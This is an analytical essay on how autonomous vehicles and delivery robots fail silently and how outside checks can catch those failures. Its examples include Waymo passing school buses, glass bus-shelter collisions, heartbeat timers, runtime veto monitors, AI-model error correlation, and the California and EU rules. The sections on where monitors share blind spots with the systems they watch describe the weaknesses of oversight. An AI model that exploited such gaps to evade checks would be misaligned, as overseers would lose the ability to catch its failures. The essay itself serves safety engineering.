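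A yes-or-no answer also carries no measure of how sure the operator is. Suppose that the car's own evidence made active signals 80 percent likely, and that operators answer such questions correctly 95 percent of the time, whether the signals are on or off. After a "no", Bayes' rule gives:

odds that the signals are on = (0.80 ÷ 0.20) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.21

That is a probability of about 17 percent that the signals are on, far too high for driving past a school bus. The probability is higher if the operator sees the same unclear pictures that the car could not interpret reliably. If operators wrongly answer "no" for 30 percent of active buses in those conditions, it rises to 56 percent. A car that treats the operator's answer as final discards its own evidence. The NTSB's account reports that the car drove on, but not how Waymo's software weighed the answer against that evidence.

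Waymo could ask a broader question, such as whether it is safe and legal to pass, and make the car wait if the operator is unsure. Operators would take longer to answer, and some cars would be delayed behind buses with their signals off. But a short delay is better than the risk of driving past children who are boarding.

Some press reports go further than the evidence. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), presents a cause as settled, although the NTSB has not determined one. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing traffic prompted the car's question, but the NTSB describes both without saying that one led to the other.

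Why the operator answered "no" is also unknown. Each explanation in this table is conjecture.

| Possible explanation | Reason to consider it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Passing traffic made the bus look inactive | Another vehicle drove past just before the answer | The operator's own account |
| The lights looked off in the pictures | The lights were strobing, and Waymo has worked with the school district on tests of stop-arm lighting | What the operator saw, and for how long |
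| The operator misunderstood the question | "Active signals" could suggest turn signals | The operator's training and on-screen instructions |
| The operator answered in a hurry | Waymo's average answer takes a matter of seconds | The time between this question and its answer |

The NTSB, like the industry, defines remote assistance as information or advice given to a car that is driving itself. Waymo's engineers therefore decided what questions the car would send and how it would use the answers, so "human error" would be an incomplete explanation even if the operator made a mistake.

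More evidence may come in 2027. CBS News reported in January 2026 that the NTSB investigation could take 12 to 14 months. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's review of the recall will also examine what caused the incidents after the fix. If other cars also passed buses because operators gave wrong answers, fixing the driving software would not have prevented those incidents unless Waymo also changed the question or how its cars use the answer.

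## Checks that do not rely on the robot's own report

The Waymo car on East Oltorf Street did ask a question. When a robot asks nothing, the warning has to come from another source, such as a timer on a server, a camera on a wall, separately built software or a person nearby. Each of these can miss failures too, and a check helps only if it can catch some that the robot misses.

### Timers and map rules on a server

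The simplest check is for a server to raise an alarm when a robot stops sending its regular status messages, called heartbeats. Missing heartbeats can also reveal that the whole fleet has lost its connection. The server has to time the heartbeats, because a robot that has lost power or its connection can't report the loss.

Engineers have to decide how many missing messages should count as a failure. Take 1,000 robots that each send a heartbeat every five seconds, day and night, over a network that loses 2 percent of messages at random. If three missing messages in a row trigger an alarm, the alarm comes after about 15 seconds, and the fleet produces about 135 false alarms a day. Waiting for five takes 25 seconds and reduces false alarms to about one every 18 days. A real network would cause more false alarms because losses come in runs. For example, a robot in an underpass may lose every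 message until it comes out.

A regular heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. If the driving software freezes while a separate communications program carries on, the server will keep receiving normal heartbeats from a robot that can't move. Engineers can prevent this by including in each message a counter that only the driving software can advance. The counter wouldn't reveal mistakes that the driving software itself doesn't detect. For example, the cars that passed school buses in Austin could have sent normal heartbeats throughout.

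A no-progress timer raises an alarm when a robot has not moved along its route for a set time. It can catch a robot whose policy has stalled without any measured fault. If the Coco robot in Miami really stood on the tracks for 15 minutes, a two-minute timer would have left about 13 minutes to act, whether or not the robot had asked for help. But robots also stop at red lights and customers' doors, so a short limit everywhere would cause constant false alarms. With a map, the limit can vary by location, perhaps ten seconds on a rail crossing and ten minutes outside a restaurant.

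Map rules can also catch a robot that is moving normally in the wrong place. Waymo's cars entered planned construction zones in Phoenix after failing to recognise ramp-closure signs. A server with an up-to-date list of closures could have checked each car's position against it, regardless of what the car had recognised. This check would fail if the closure were unplanned or the list were out of date.

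The no-progress timer and the map rule usually depend on the position the robot reports, which may be wrong. A separate satellite tracker with its own battery and modem would remove most of this dependence, although tall buildings can cause errors of several metres in its readings.

### Cameras on walls and on other robots

A fixed camera can show that a robot has tipped over, blocked a doorway or stopped on a track, even if the robot's own sensors have failed. The cameras on Austin's school buses recorded passings that had gone unreported, but police reviewed much of the video only weeks later. To prevent an injury, software would have to recognise the event as it happened, identify the car and alert the company within seconds. This is easier in a warehouse, where the owner controls both the cameras and the robots, than in a city with cameras in only some places.

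Another robot can act as a moving camera. Its different viewpoint and lens may reveal an obstruction hidden from the first robot or damage to the first robot's sensors. But cars in the same fleet usually run the same software, so a second car might have been no better at recognising the closed freeway lanes that seven Waymo cars entered in one day.

### What a shared cause costs

In the earlier example of 1,000 dangerous situations, the robots failed to report 100. Suppose an outside check also misses 10 percent of dangerous situations. If the two fail independently, 1 percent of the situations (0.10 × 0.10), or 10, will be missed by both.

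Now suppose that a fifth of each one's misses have a shared cause, such as fog. That cause defeats both in 2 percent of dangerous situations. The other 8 percent of misses remain independent, so the proportion that both miss is approximately:

0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264

About 26 dangers now get past both checks instead of 10. Reliability engineers call the fraction of misses with a shared cause the beta factor. The table shows results for different beta factors and for a third check, assuming that the shared cause defeats every check.

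| Number of checks, each missing 10% | Share of misses with a common cause | Dangers that all of them miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100 |
| 2 | None | 10 |
| 2 | One tenth | 18 |
| 2 | One fifth | 26 |
| 2 | One half | 53 |
| 3 | None | 1 |
| 3 | One fifth | 21 |

Adding a third check with the same weakness reduces the misses from 26 to 21. Halving the shared fraction instead reduces them to 18. A company with two checks may therefore gain more by making them less alike than by buying a third.

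Engineers should test an outside check on the robot's known failures, because those are the cases that matter and a representative set of dangers can understate how often the check misses them. In this example, the check would miss 10 percent of the dangers in a representative set, but about 26 percent of those the robot had already missed.

A check can fail for the same reason as the robot if the two share sensors, software, training data, a power supply or communications. The table lists what each check may still share with the robot.

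| Check | Sensors | Software and training data | Power and communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer on a server | The robot's own position estimate, unless it has a separate tracker | Little | The robot's network connection |
| Fixed camera | None | Possibly similar training images | Little, except in an area-wide outage |
| Another robot in the fleet | Different units of the same type | Usually all of it | The same network and servers |
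| Separate monitor on the robot | Often the same cameras | Depends on who built and trained it | Usually the same battery |
| A bystander's phone call | None | None | Possibly the mobile network, and the company's staff |

A check can share the robot's connection and still work when that connection fails. A server timer does, because missing messages trigger it. But a fixed camera that needs the same connection would send nothing, and someone might take that to mean there is no problem.

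### Clear glass in Chicago

At about 4 p.m. on March 22, 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, described a "Swiss cheese" approach in which three internal sensors and several cameras cover one another's gaps. He said that when one sensor fails, the others usually catch the failure, but this time all three failed at once.

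Kashani did not name the sensors or say whether they had malfunctioned. More likely they were working but did not detect the glass, since it was hard to see in video from the robot. His account comes from Serve, the company responsible, which does not appear to have published the sensor data. Vijay Kumar, an engineering dean at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected changes in the light or in reflections from the glass. He also said that dirt and snow make glass easier to detect, so rain can make a shelter harder for a robot to avoid by washing it.

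One difficult material can cause several sensors to fail, even if they work well on average. In a hypothetical case, 10 percent of dangerous obstacles are clear glass, and three sensors each miss 10 percent of all obstacles. Two sensors use light and have trouble with glass, and the third uses ultrasound.

| Sensor (all figures assumed) | Glass missed | Other obstacles missed | All obstacles missed |
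|---|---|---|---|
| Light-based sensor A | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Light-based sensor B | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Ultrasound | 5% | 10.6% | 10% |

Even if sensors A and B make unrelated mistakes on any one obstacle, both miss 3.25 percent of all obstacles (0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05²), most of them glass. Sensor A and ultrasound both miss only 0.75 percent, less than the 1 percent expected if their misses were independent.

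Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, describe this effect for computer programs. In general:

share that both miss = (average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two checks do badly on the same cases and negative when one does well where the other does badly. Engineers should therefore choose a second check that does well where the first is weak, even if its average accuracy is no better.

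Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is developing an ultrasonic sensor to detect glass, since sound does not pass through it as light does. Serve made a quicker change, updating its software to slow robots near bus shelters. At half the speed, a robot hits with a quarter of the energy and its sensors have more time to detect an obstacle. The rule slows the robot even if every sensor misses the glass, but it does not cover glass doors or shelters missing from the map.

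Two days after the Serve collision, a Coco robot hit another Chicago bus shelter. Carl Hansen of Coco said that dull light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had decided to steer around a post and through the shelter. A remote operator adds human judgement but sees through the robot's cameras, so clear glass can mislead both the operator and the robot. Coco has since told its operators never to drive through a shelter.

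Robots can also test their sensors against one another. *Self-Debugging Robots*, by Thierauf and Scheutz, describes a robot whose blocked head camera made it register obstacles everywhere. The robot first tried to look at its own gripper, which showed that either the camera or the arm had failed. It then moved the gripper in front of its laser scanner, which detected it, so the arm worked and the fault had to be in the camera's view.

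This works well for locating a fault that has already stopped the robot, but less well for finding a silent failure, because Thierauf and Scheutz treat agreement between similar sensors as evidence that each is working. At the Chicago shelter, three sensors may all have indicated a clear path.

### Programs and models that share mistakes

Separately written programs can share weaknesses too. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without working together. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

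They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, and six made no mistakes. But on 1,255 of the inputs, two or more programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases, a figure calculated from the test statistic in the paper. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Different students made mistakes on the same inputs because those inputs were harder, not because the students had copied one another. The experiment used student programmers and one specification, so its tenfold excess is not a general rate. But the experiment does show that hiring a second team is not enough to justify multiplying the two miss rates.

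AI models also tend to share mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models choosing wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) also found that as models became more capable, their mistakes became more similar.

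Those studies tested written questions, so their rates don't carry over to robots. Robot models could still plausibly share errors. π0 and OpenVLA come from different teams, but both use versions of SigLIP, a network that turns images into numbers. A monitor built on one could share some of the other's visual weaknesses.

A test of Liu and colleagues' two-part failure detector gives more direct evidence. With OpenVLA, both halves missed the same 13 of 75 failures, and at least one half missed 34. That makes 47 misses in total, counting the shared ones twice. If the misses were independent, the halves would be expected to share at most about 7, nearly half the actual number. A separately built monitor might do better, since these two halves belong to one system, but nobody appears to have measured the overlap for a working fleet.

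### A monitor that can veto actions

An alarm to a remote operator may come too late for a moving robot, but a separate monitor on the robot could block an unsafe action before it begins. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews research on this idea under the name "runtime action authorisation". The review, written by Or, who runs a company called STATE16, proposes a way to organise such checks but does not test a finished system.

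The policy proposes an action, and a separate layer decides whether to allow it, change it, block it, switch to a fallback or call a person. Under Or's seven conditions for allowing it, the action has to fit the task, rest on reliable information about the surroundings, be physically possible, stay safe over the next few moments and obey local rules. A safe fallback also has to exist, and the software has to record enough for someone to reconstruct the decision.

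Or gives the example of a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second. Its stopping distance is:

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + margin

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres of clear floor to stop. If only 0.8 metres is confirmed clear, the monitor should block the movement, however high the policy's confidence is.

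This calculation fails if the monitor measures the clear floor on the same outdated map as the policy. If a pallet is missing from the map, 0.8 metres of clear floor could look like 3, and the monitor would approve the movement. Or therefore treats the reliability of the map as a separate condition and says a monitor should ideally not depend entirely on the model it is checking. A second distance sensor would make the monitor more independent than a second calculation with the same data.

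Researchers have tested some parts of this proposal, but the review reports no test of the whole.

| Part of the proposal | Evidence | What remains untested or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting unsafe plans from language-controlled robots | A system called RoboGuard reduced unsafe execution from 92% to below 2.5% | Ordinary mistakes in perception, which need no harmful instruction |
| Keeping movements within physical limits | Safety filters can give mathematical guarantees | The guarantees weaken if the robot's position or the model of its motion is wrong |
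| Judging whether sensor information is reliable | Tests of uncertainty scores and detectors of unfamiliar inputs | How reliable the information must be for a particular action |
| Applying all seven conditions and recording each decision | None in the review | Whether the combination reduces silent failures |

RoboGuard's result is impressive, but it mostly concerns people trying to make a robot do harm. The school bus passings involved no such instruction.

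In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) tested a narrower monitor on a real robot arm. It scores a proposed action by whether the object is visible, recognisable and well positioned for grasping. If the score is too low, the monitor calculates a different action to bring the robot back to a state from which the policy should succeed. They trained it on failures in a realistic simulation, which avoided damage to the arm. With the monitor, policies that had failed when someone disturbed the task succeeded consistently.

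This is evidence that a monitor can correct actions in time, at least for grasping. But the monitor's score depends on what the robot can see, so a displaced camera could mislead both the monitor and the policy. The guarantee Ahmed and Begum describe also depends on the monitor having learned the safe region correctly.

Or also proposes measures for comparing monitors, including the share of unsafe actions a monitor intervenes in and the share it stops before they begin. If a monitor intervened in 90 of 100 unsafe actions, but 25 of those interventions came after the robot had started to move, it would score 90 percent on the first measure and 65 percent on the second. Only the second score should count in a safety argument for a fast-moving robot.

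The monitor also needs a safe alternative to the action it blocks. A rule that blocked all movement after a collision would have stopped the Cruise car from dragging a pedestrian in 2023, but the same rule would leave a robot on the tracks after it was hit at a rail crossing.

### Reports from people and California's 30-second rule

Bystanders don't rely on the robot's sensors, software or training data. They can also recognise dangers that robots rarely have a category for, such as a firefighter waving a car away. But a bystander's report only helps if someone notices the danger, knows whom to call and gets through, and the company then identifies the robot and acts. If each of these five steps worked 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 33 percent of dangers would lead to action.

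City complaint lines are only a partial check. In December 2025, Chicago added a category for delivery robots to 311, its line for non-emergency requests. The category should help the city find shelters or pavements where problems recur, but someone who sees a robot on a rail track needs to reach a person who can stop it.

California now requires a faster channel for emergency services. The state enacted AB 1777 on September 27, 2024 (CalMatters, *AB 1777*, 2024), and the law's emergency-response duties began on July 1, 2026. *California AB 1777* (Khorrami Martinez, 2026), a law firm's summary from later that month, lists the duties and does not mention any delay.

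The text reproduced by FindLaw requires companies with driverless vehicles to staff a telephone line for emergency officials and have a remote human operator answer within 30 seconds. Each vehicle also needs a two-way voice device that lets nearby officials reach a person within 30 seconds. That person must be able to immobilise the vehicle, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. Officials can also send a message asking a company to keep its vehicles out of an emergency area, and the company must issue that instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

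These deadlines are for answering and for issuing an instruction, not for clearing the road, so a company could answer in 20 seconds and still take half an hour to move a disabled car. Large trucks are exempt from the voice-device requirement but still need the telephone line. The law covers vehicles operating under California's autonomous-vehicle permits, so it does not apply to a delivery robot without one. The telephone line is for police, dispatchers and other emergency officials, so a bystander would have to call 911 first.

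The law also requires companies to monitor each vehicle's status continuously, and requires the person answering to have "situational awareness" of all their vehicles on public roads. It does not define either phrase. With thousands of cars, that awareness will presumably come from a screen showing what the cars report. If a firefighter says that a car is blocking a hose and the screen shows a normal trip, the operator needs the authority to act on the firefighter's report.

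The law also does not require the people who answer the emergency phone line to be separate from those who answer the robots' requests. During the San Francisco blackout, one surge overwhelmed both queues. Separate staff would make that less likely, and a regulator could test the phone line during a simulated outage instead of when few people are calling.

Companies have to certify compliance before California's Department of Motor Vehicles can renew, reinstate or expand a permit. The section does not require them to publish their answer times, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they meet the deadline. Another part of AB 1777 requires companies to report police citations to the department within 72 hours (Office of Assemblymember Ting, 2024). Those reports come too late to stop a car, but they can reveal a mistake that the car's software never recorded as one.

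The law also requires access to any manual override fitted for people at the scene, and training for police and firefighters. San Francisco's fireworks jam happened three days after these duties began. Mayor Lurie reported that the overrides had not worked as designed, so a control should not be assumed to work just because the law requires it.

### The European supervisory function

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as robots that carry goods around a warehouse. It excludes motor vehicles approved for the road, so it does not cover robotaxis. It probably does cover sidewalk delivery robots.

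Where relevant, the machinery must have a "supervisory function", a device through which a person receives information remotely and can give only a few orders: to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. The information must give "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and position and alert the supervisor to present or impending dangers. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

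This last rule protects against lost supervision, because the machine can't keep working unsupervised. It protects much less against mistakes the robot doesn't recognize. The supervisor's information comes from the machine, so a robot that does not detect a danger may send no alert. Live video would help a supervisor who was watching, but the regulation describes the surveillance as non-permanent.

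One clause allows the function's remote actions only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. Read literally, this would prevent a remote emergency stop after a robot's camera had failed, even though a failed camera is a good reason to stop. Official guidance or technical standards may settle on a more sensible reading.

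Under another part of the regulation, autonomous mobile machinery must work inside an enclosed and protected zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. A gate that cuts the robots' power when someone opens it is a more independent safeguard, because it works regardless of what the robots detect. A warehouse could install one, but it would be useless on a public pavement.

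The EU Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). Its requirements for AI are still changing. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, moving the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2, 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

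Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves a gap of about two years in binding rules on matters such as training data. The gap is real, but manufacturers will still have to meet the general safety requirements, including the supervisory function. The more lasting weakness for silent failures is that the supervisory function relies on the machine's own information, and moving the AI rules from one law to another will not necessarily change that.

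### When extra checks cause too many false alarms

Every extra check can wrongly flag a healthy robot. If each of Or's seven conditions wrongly blocked 1 percent of safe actions, independently of the others, together they would block 6.8 percent. A robot that proposed one action a second would stop unnecessarily about four times a minute. Engineers would soon loosen the limits or turn the monitor off.

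False alarms also make people slower to respond, as happened with the drone pilots. In the fleet with 1,000 dangers, the robots reported 900. An outside check that shared a fifth of its misses with the robots would flag about 74 of the other 100. If operators originally acted in time on 95 percent of flags, they dealt with 855 dangers. With 974 flagged, they would deal with more than 855 as long as they acted in time on at least 88 percent. A check that raised too many false alarms could push them below that level, and they would then deal with fewer dangers than they did without it.

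A second check can filter out many of the first check's false alarms. Suppose a fleet does 5,000 jobs a day and fails silently at five. The first check flags 90 percent of the failures and 1 percent of the healthy jobs, giving 4.5 correct alarms and 50 false ones. A camera check then keeps 90 percent of the correct alarms and 5 percent of the false ones. Operators receive about four correct alarms a day and two or three false ones. The camera check adds a short delay, and the two checks together miss about one failure a day.

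These figures assume that the two stages make independent mistakes, but false alarms can also have shared causes. In Liu and colleagues' test with OpenVLA, both halves wrongly flagged the same 6 successful runs, although independent mistakes would have produced at most 2 or 3 such overlaps. A shadow or a plastic bag that triggers a false alarm in the first check may also trigger one in the second, so the filter will usually remove fewer false alarms than the multiplication suggests.

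Some checks don't need an operator. A robot can slow down near every bus shelter, even when the glass is easy to see, which adds a few seconds. Before calling anyone, a server can request a new picture from a stationary robot. Companies can reserve immediate alarms for rare and serious events, such as a robot stopped on a rail crossing. The objection is strongest against learned monitors that evaluate every movement.

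## Estimating how many failures went unreported

A company can count the dangers its checks catch, but to decide whether it needs more checks, it also has to know how many dangers get past every check. Researchers testing failure detectors in a laboratory know how every run ended, but on a working fleet, people mostly look at a recording only after a robot, a check or a bystander has flagged something.

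### Why a log hides its own misses

Suppose a company divides its fleet's operation into 30-second segments, and 1,000 of every million contain a danger. Reviewers check every segment the software flags and no others. The company then installs a new version that flags fewer segments.

| Per million segments (all figures assumed) | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Segments flagged | 10,000 | 4,000 |
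| Dangers among the flagged segments | 900 | 600 |
| Flagged dangers that operators reached too late | 45 | 12 |
| Dangers in unflagged segments | 100 | 400 |
| Failure rate calculated from the log | 5% | 2% |
| True share of dangers missed | 14.5% | 41.2% |

A manager who has only the log sees the failure rate fall by more than half, with 6,000 fewer segments to review, but the true share of dangers missed has almost tripled. Operators are quicker because they have fewer flags to deal with, and the logged failure rate no longer includes the 300 dangers that the new software has stopped flagging.

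The software's own miss rate is:

unflagged dangers ÷ (flagged dangers + unflagged dangers)

Reviewing the flagged segments more carefully won't supply the number of unflagged dangers.

### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct way to estimate unreported failures is to review a random sample of unflagged segments. Suppose reviewers watch 3,000 and find no missed dangers. If a share p of all unflagged segments contains a danger, the chance of finding none in 3,000 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent, so the 95 percent upper limit on p is about 0.1 percent. For any sample with no missed dangers, this limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of segments reviewed.

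An upper limit of 0.1 percent still allows 1,000 misses in a million segments. The new software in the example misses 400 per million, and a review of 3,000 unflagged segments would find no misses about 30 percent of the time. With the old software, the same review would find none about 74 percent of the time. Finding no misses is therefore only weak evidence of which version is running.

| Segments reviewed, no misses found | 95% upper limit on misses per million | Review time at 2 minutes each |
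|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 100 | 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 10 | 10,000 hours |

The calculation assumes that every unflagged segment could have entered the sample. If robots upload no video when they lose their connection, the limit doesn't cover those periods, which may be the most dangerous ones. The calculation also assumes that the segments are roughly independent. Three thousand segments from 50 trips give much less information than 3,000 from different trips, because segments from one trip share the same weather, streets and robot.

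The estimate also depends on how many dangers reviewers notice. If they notice only 80 percent, the upper limit rises from 1,000 to about 1,250 per million. A company can measure the share they notice by slipping recordings of known dangers into the review. Even good reviewers may overlook a glass wall or a person beside the robot if they have only the robot's own video.

### Sampling more heavily where danger is likely

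Simple random review is a poor way to find rare failures in a large fleet. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey. That is about 40 million segments of a tenth of a mile. If only one of those segments contained an illegal school bus passing, a random sample of 3,000 segments would have about a 1 in 13,000 chance of including it.

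Reviewers can do better by taking more of the sample from places where danger is likely, then correcting for having done so.

| Unflagged operation (all figures assumed) | Segments | Reviewed | Misses found | Segments each one stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near school buses, rail crossings and roadworks | 20,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Everywhere else | 980,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 980 | 0 |

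Reviewers watched one in ten of the segments in the risky places, so each miss they found there counts as ten in the estimate. Without that correction, 6 misses in 3,000 segments would give an estimate of 2,000 per million, more than 30 times the corrected estimate of 60.

The zero in the bottom row is much less certain than the 60 above it. Finding no misses in 1,000 segments is consistent with as many as about 2,900 misses in that whole group, and a single miss there would have raised the total estimate from 60 to 1,040. Concentrating on risky places is a good way to find failures that engineers can fix, but it leaves a looser upper limit on the number of failures elsewhere.

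The company should choose the risky segments using sources such as maps, railway timetables and lists of road closures, rather than the robot's own labels. If a car never recognised a school bus, its records would put that segment in the ordinary group. Koopman mentions that online apps track school buses and suggests Waymo could have used them to keep its cars away from the buses. A company could use the same location data to select recordings for review.

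### Comparing two sources

Another method comes from wildlife research, in which biologists mark some animals, release them and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Suppose public reports reveal 40 incidents, a search of the company's logs finds 60, and 12 appear in both lists. The log search found 12 of the 40 publicly reported incidents, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all incidents, the total is:

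40 × 60 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents (40 + 60 − 12), so about 112 of the estimated 200 are on neither list. The estimate is rough because only 12 incidents appear on both lists. A standard version of the formula for small samples gives a total of 191, with a 95 percent interval from about 117 to 265.

That interval leaves out the largest source of error, which is that the two lists may tend to include the same incidents. A car that blocks a busy junction for an hour attracts phone calls and leaves an obvious trace in the log, while a car that briefly enters the wrong lane at 3 a.m. may do neither. If being in one list tripled the odds of being in the other, about 336 incidents would be missing from both and the total would be 424. The strength of this tendency can't be estimated from the two lists alone. A third list would help, but it still wouldn't account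 for incidents that no source could have found.

Lists can also overlap because one source copied the other. Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses by late November 2025, and Waymo linked 12 citations to its software defect. If all 12 came from the district's cameras, the formula gives 19 × 12 ÷ 12 = 19, which would wrongly suggest that none were missed.

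Matching mistakes also affect the estimate. If four more incidents were in both lists but were recorded with different times or street names, the overlap would be 16 and the estimate would fall to 150.

Public reports probably miss many incidents. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a January 2023 letter from San Francisco's transportation agency about robotaxis stopping in traffic. The agency wrote that the reported stops were probably a fraction of the total, partly because many people wouldn't think of calling 911 about a stopped car. It didn't estimate the fraction and had no company log to compare with its calls.

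In California, the police notices of traffic violations that companies must report under AB 1777 may now be a better second source. Officers have been able to issue these notices since July 1, 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, though the Assembly's paper gives January 1 as the starting date. Each notice records the licence plate, date, time and place, which makes matching easy. To keep the two sources separate, a company would have to search its logs before looking at the notices. If staff searched the logs for the incidents in the notices, the overlap would be nearly complete and the estimate would be too low.

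### Planting faults

Engineers can also plant faults deliberately and count how many the software flags. They might freeze a robot's camera image on a closed course, hold back its status messages, or put a recording of a past emergency into the request queue. If the software flags 180 of 200 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 85 to 93 percent.

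The test measures different things depending on where engineers plant the fault. A frozen camera image tests the failure detector, the triage software and the operator together, while a recorded request placed in the queue tests only the ranking and the operator. Waymo could show operators recordings of school buses with their lights flashing and count how many wrongly answer "No", as an operator did in Austin in January. This would measure how often operators make that mistake, but not how often cars fail to request help.

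Using the 90 percent figure to estimate the number of real failures assumes that they are as easy to flag as planted ones. If the software flagged 45 real failures during the same period, dividing by 0.9 gives a total of 50, so it missed 5. But if it catches only 45 percent of real failures, the total is 100 and it missed 55. Planted faults are likely to be easier to flag, because engineers can plant only faults they have thought of and may have designed the detector to catch the same ones.

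Companies already have some material for such tests. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and robotaxis, says in its letter that when a remote session could have gone better, it recreates the event in simulation to train its operators. The company could plant the same scenes as tests, but they would cover only the kinds of trouble that had already led to a remote session.

Operators who expect a drill are more alert than usual, so drills should come without warning. Companies also need to avoid delaying real help, but if they hold drills only when the queue is short, they won't learn what happens when it is long. Software could withdraw a planted request as soon as a real one needs the operator, and a company could rehearse a large surge in simulation.

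### Rescoring requests without seeing the software's score

Reviewers can find silent failures by checking a random sample of the operation that wasn't flagged. To find requests that the software ranked too low, they have to judge the urgency of requests again. They shouldn't see the software's score or the request's place in the queue, because people tend to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen. They also shouldn't know how the request ended, since a dangerous situation may look routine once an operator has resolved it.

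Suppose the software puts 1,000 requests in its urgent group and 9,000 in its routine group, and reviewers rescore 250 from each.

| Software's ranking (all figures assumed) | Requests | Rescored | Judged dangerous | Estimated dangerous in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1,000 | 250 | 100 | 400 |
| Routine | 9,000 | 250 | 5 | 180 |

In the sample, 5 of the 105 dangerous requests, or about 5 percent, had a routine score. Each routine request in the sample represents 36 requests, while each urgent one represents 4. With this weighting, the software ranked an estimated 180 of 580 dangerous requests as routine, or 31 percent. The estimate of 180 is based on only five cases and has a 95 percent interval of about 60 to 415, so the company should rescore more routine requests before drawing a firm conclusion.

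Two people should score each request separately, and the company should measure how often one reviewer confirms a danger that the other has identified. The overall rate of agreement can be misleading. If each reviewer calls 2 percent of requests dangerous, they will agree on about 96 percent of requests even if both choose at random, because both will call nearly everything harmless.

Reviewers can also help find the cause of a low score. They first see only the information the software had when the request arrived, then everything learned later. If they rate the request as dangerous at the first stage, the scoring rule was probably at fault. If they rate it as dangerous only at the second stage, the software lacked information, and retraining it on the same inputs won't help much. For example, the software can't distinguish a robot stuck in a car park from one stuck on a rail crossing if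 all it receives is the same motor fault code.

### What operators audit now

The letters to Senator Markey contain some of the few public descriptions of how companies review remote assistance. Tesla, whose process comes closest to the methods above, says it randomly audits help-request cases and has experienced staff judge whether the operator acted correctly. It does not say whether those staff see the outcome first, and it gives no results. Aurora reviews recorded sessions, but a recording begins only when a specialist opens the remote assistance software. May Mobility searches its database of interactions for sessions that operators could have handled better.

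All of these reviews start from contact between a vehicle and an operator, so they can't find silent failures. The senator asked only about remote assistance, and the companies may also review ordinary driving but not have mentioned it. Waymo, for example, says its field monitoring identified one of the school bus events.

Motional told the senator that remote assistance had not caused or contributed to any crash or near miss. Even if every session had been checked, the strength of that record would depend on the number of sessions, which Motional did not disclose. No failures in 300 sessions would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 percent, compared with about 0.01 percent for 30,000 sessions.

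According to Waymo (2025), an outside testing company, TÜV SÜD, audited its remote assistance programme, including a visit of several days to watch operators at work. The auditors confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Aurora says it led the group's effort to write clear definitions of remote assistance.

An audit like this can find missing training or a procedure that staff ignore. It doesn't measure how many dangers the procedures miss, and Waymo's announcement gives no such figure. TÜV SÜD had also evaluated Waymo's programme for first responders. A month after the announcement, Waymo's hotline for first responders was overwhelmed during the San Francisco blackout. Waymo may have been following the guidance throughout, since a sound procedure can fail under an unusual load.

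TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the formal argument and evidence that its cars are safe enough for public roads. Engineers can test such an argument with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with set limits. If a measurement passes its limit, a claim in the safety case is probably wrong. For silent failures, the claim might be that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged segments contain a danger, and the indicator would be the share of dangerous segments that reviewers find in a random sample of unflagged segments each month. The number of help requests per mile would be a bad indicator, because software that overlooks more dangers would request help less often and so appear safer.

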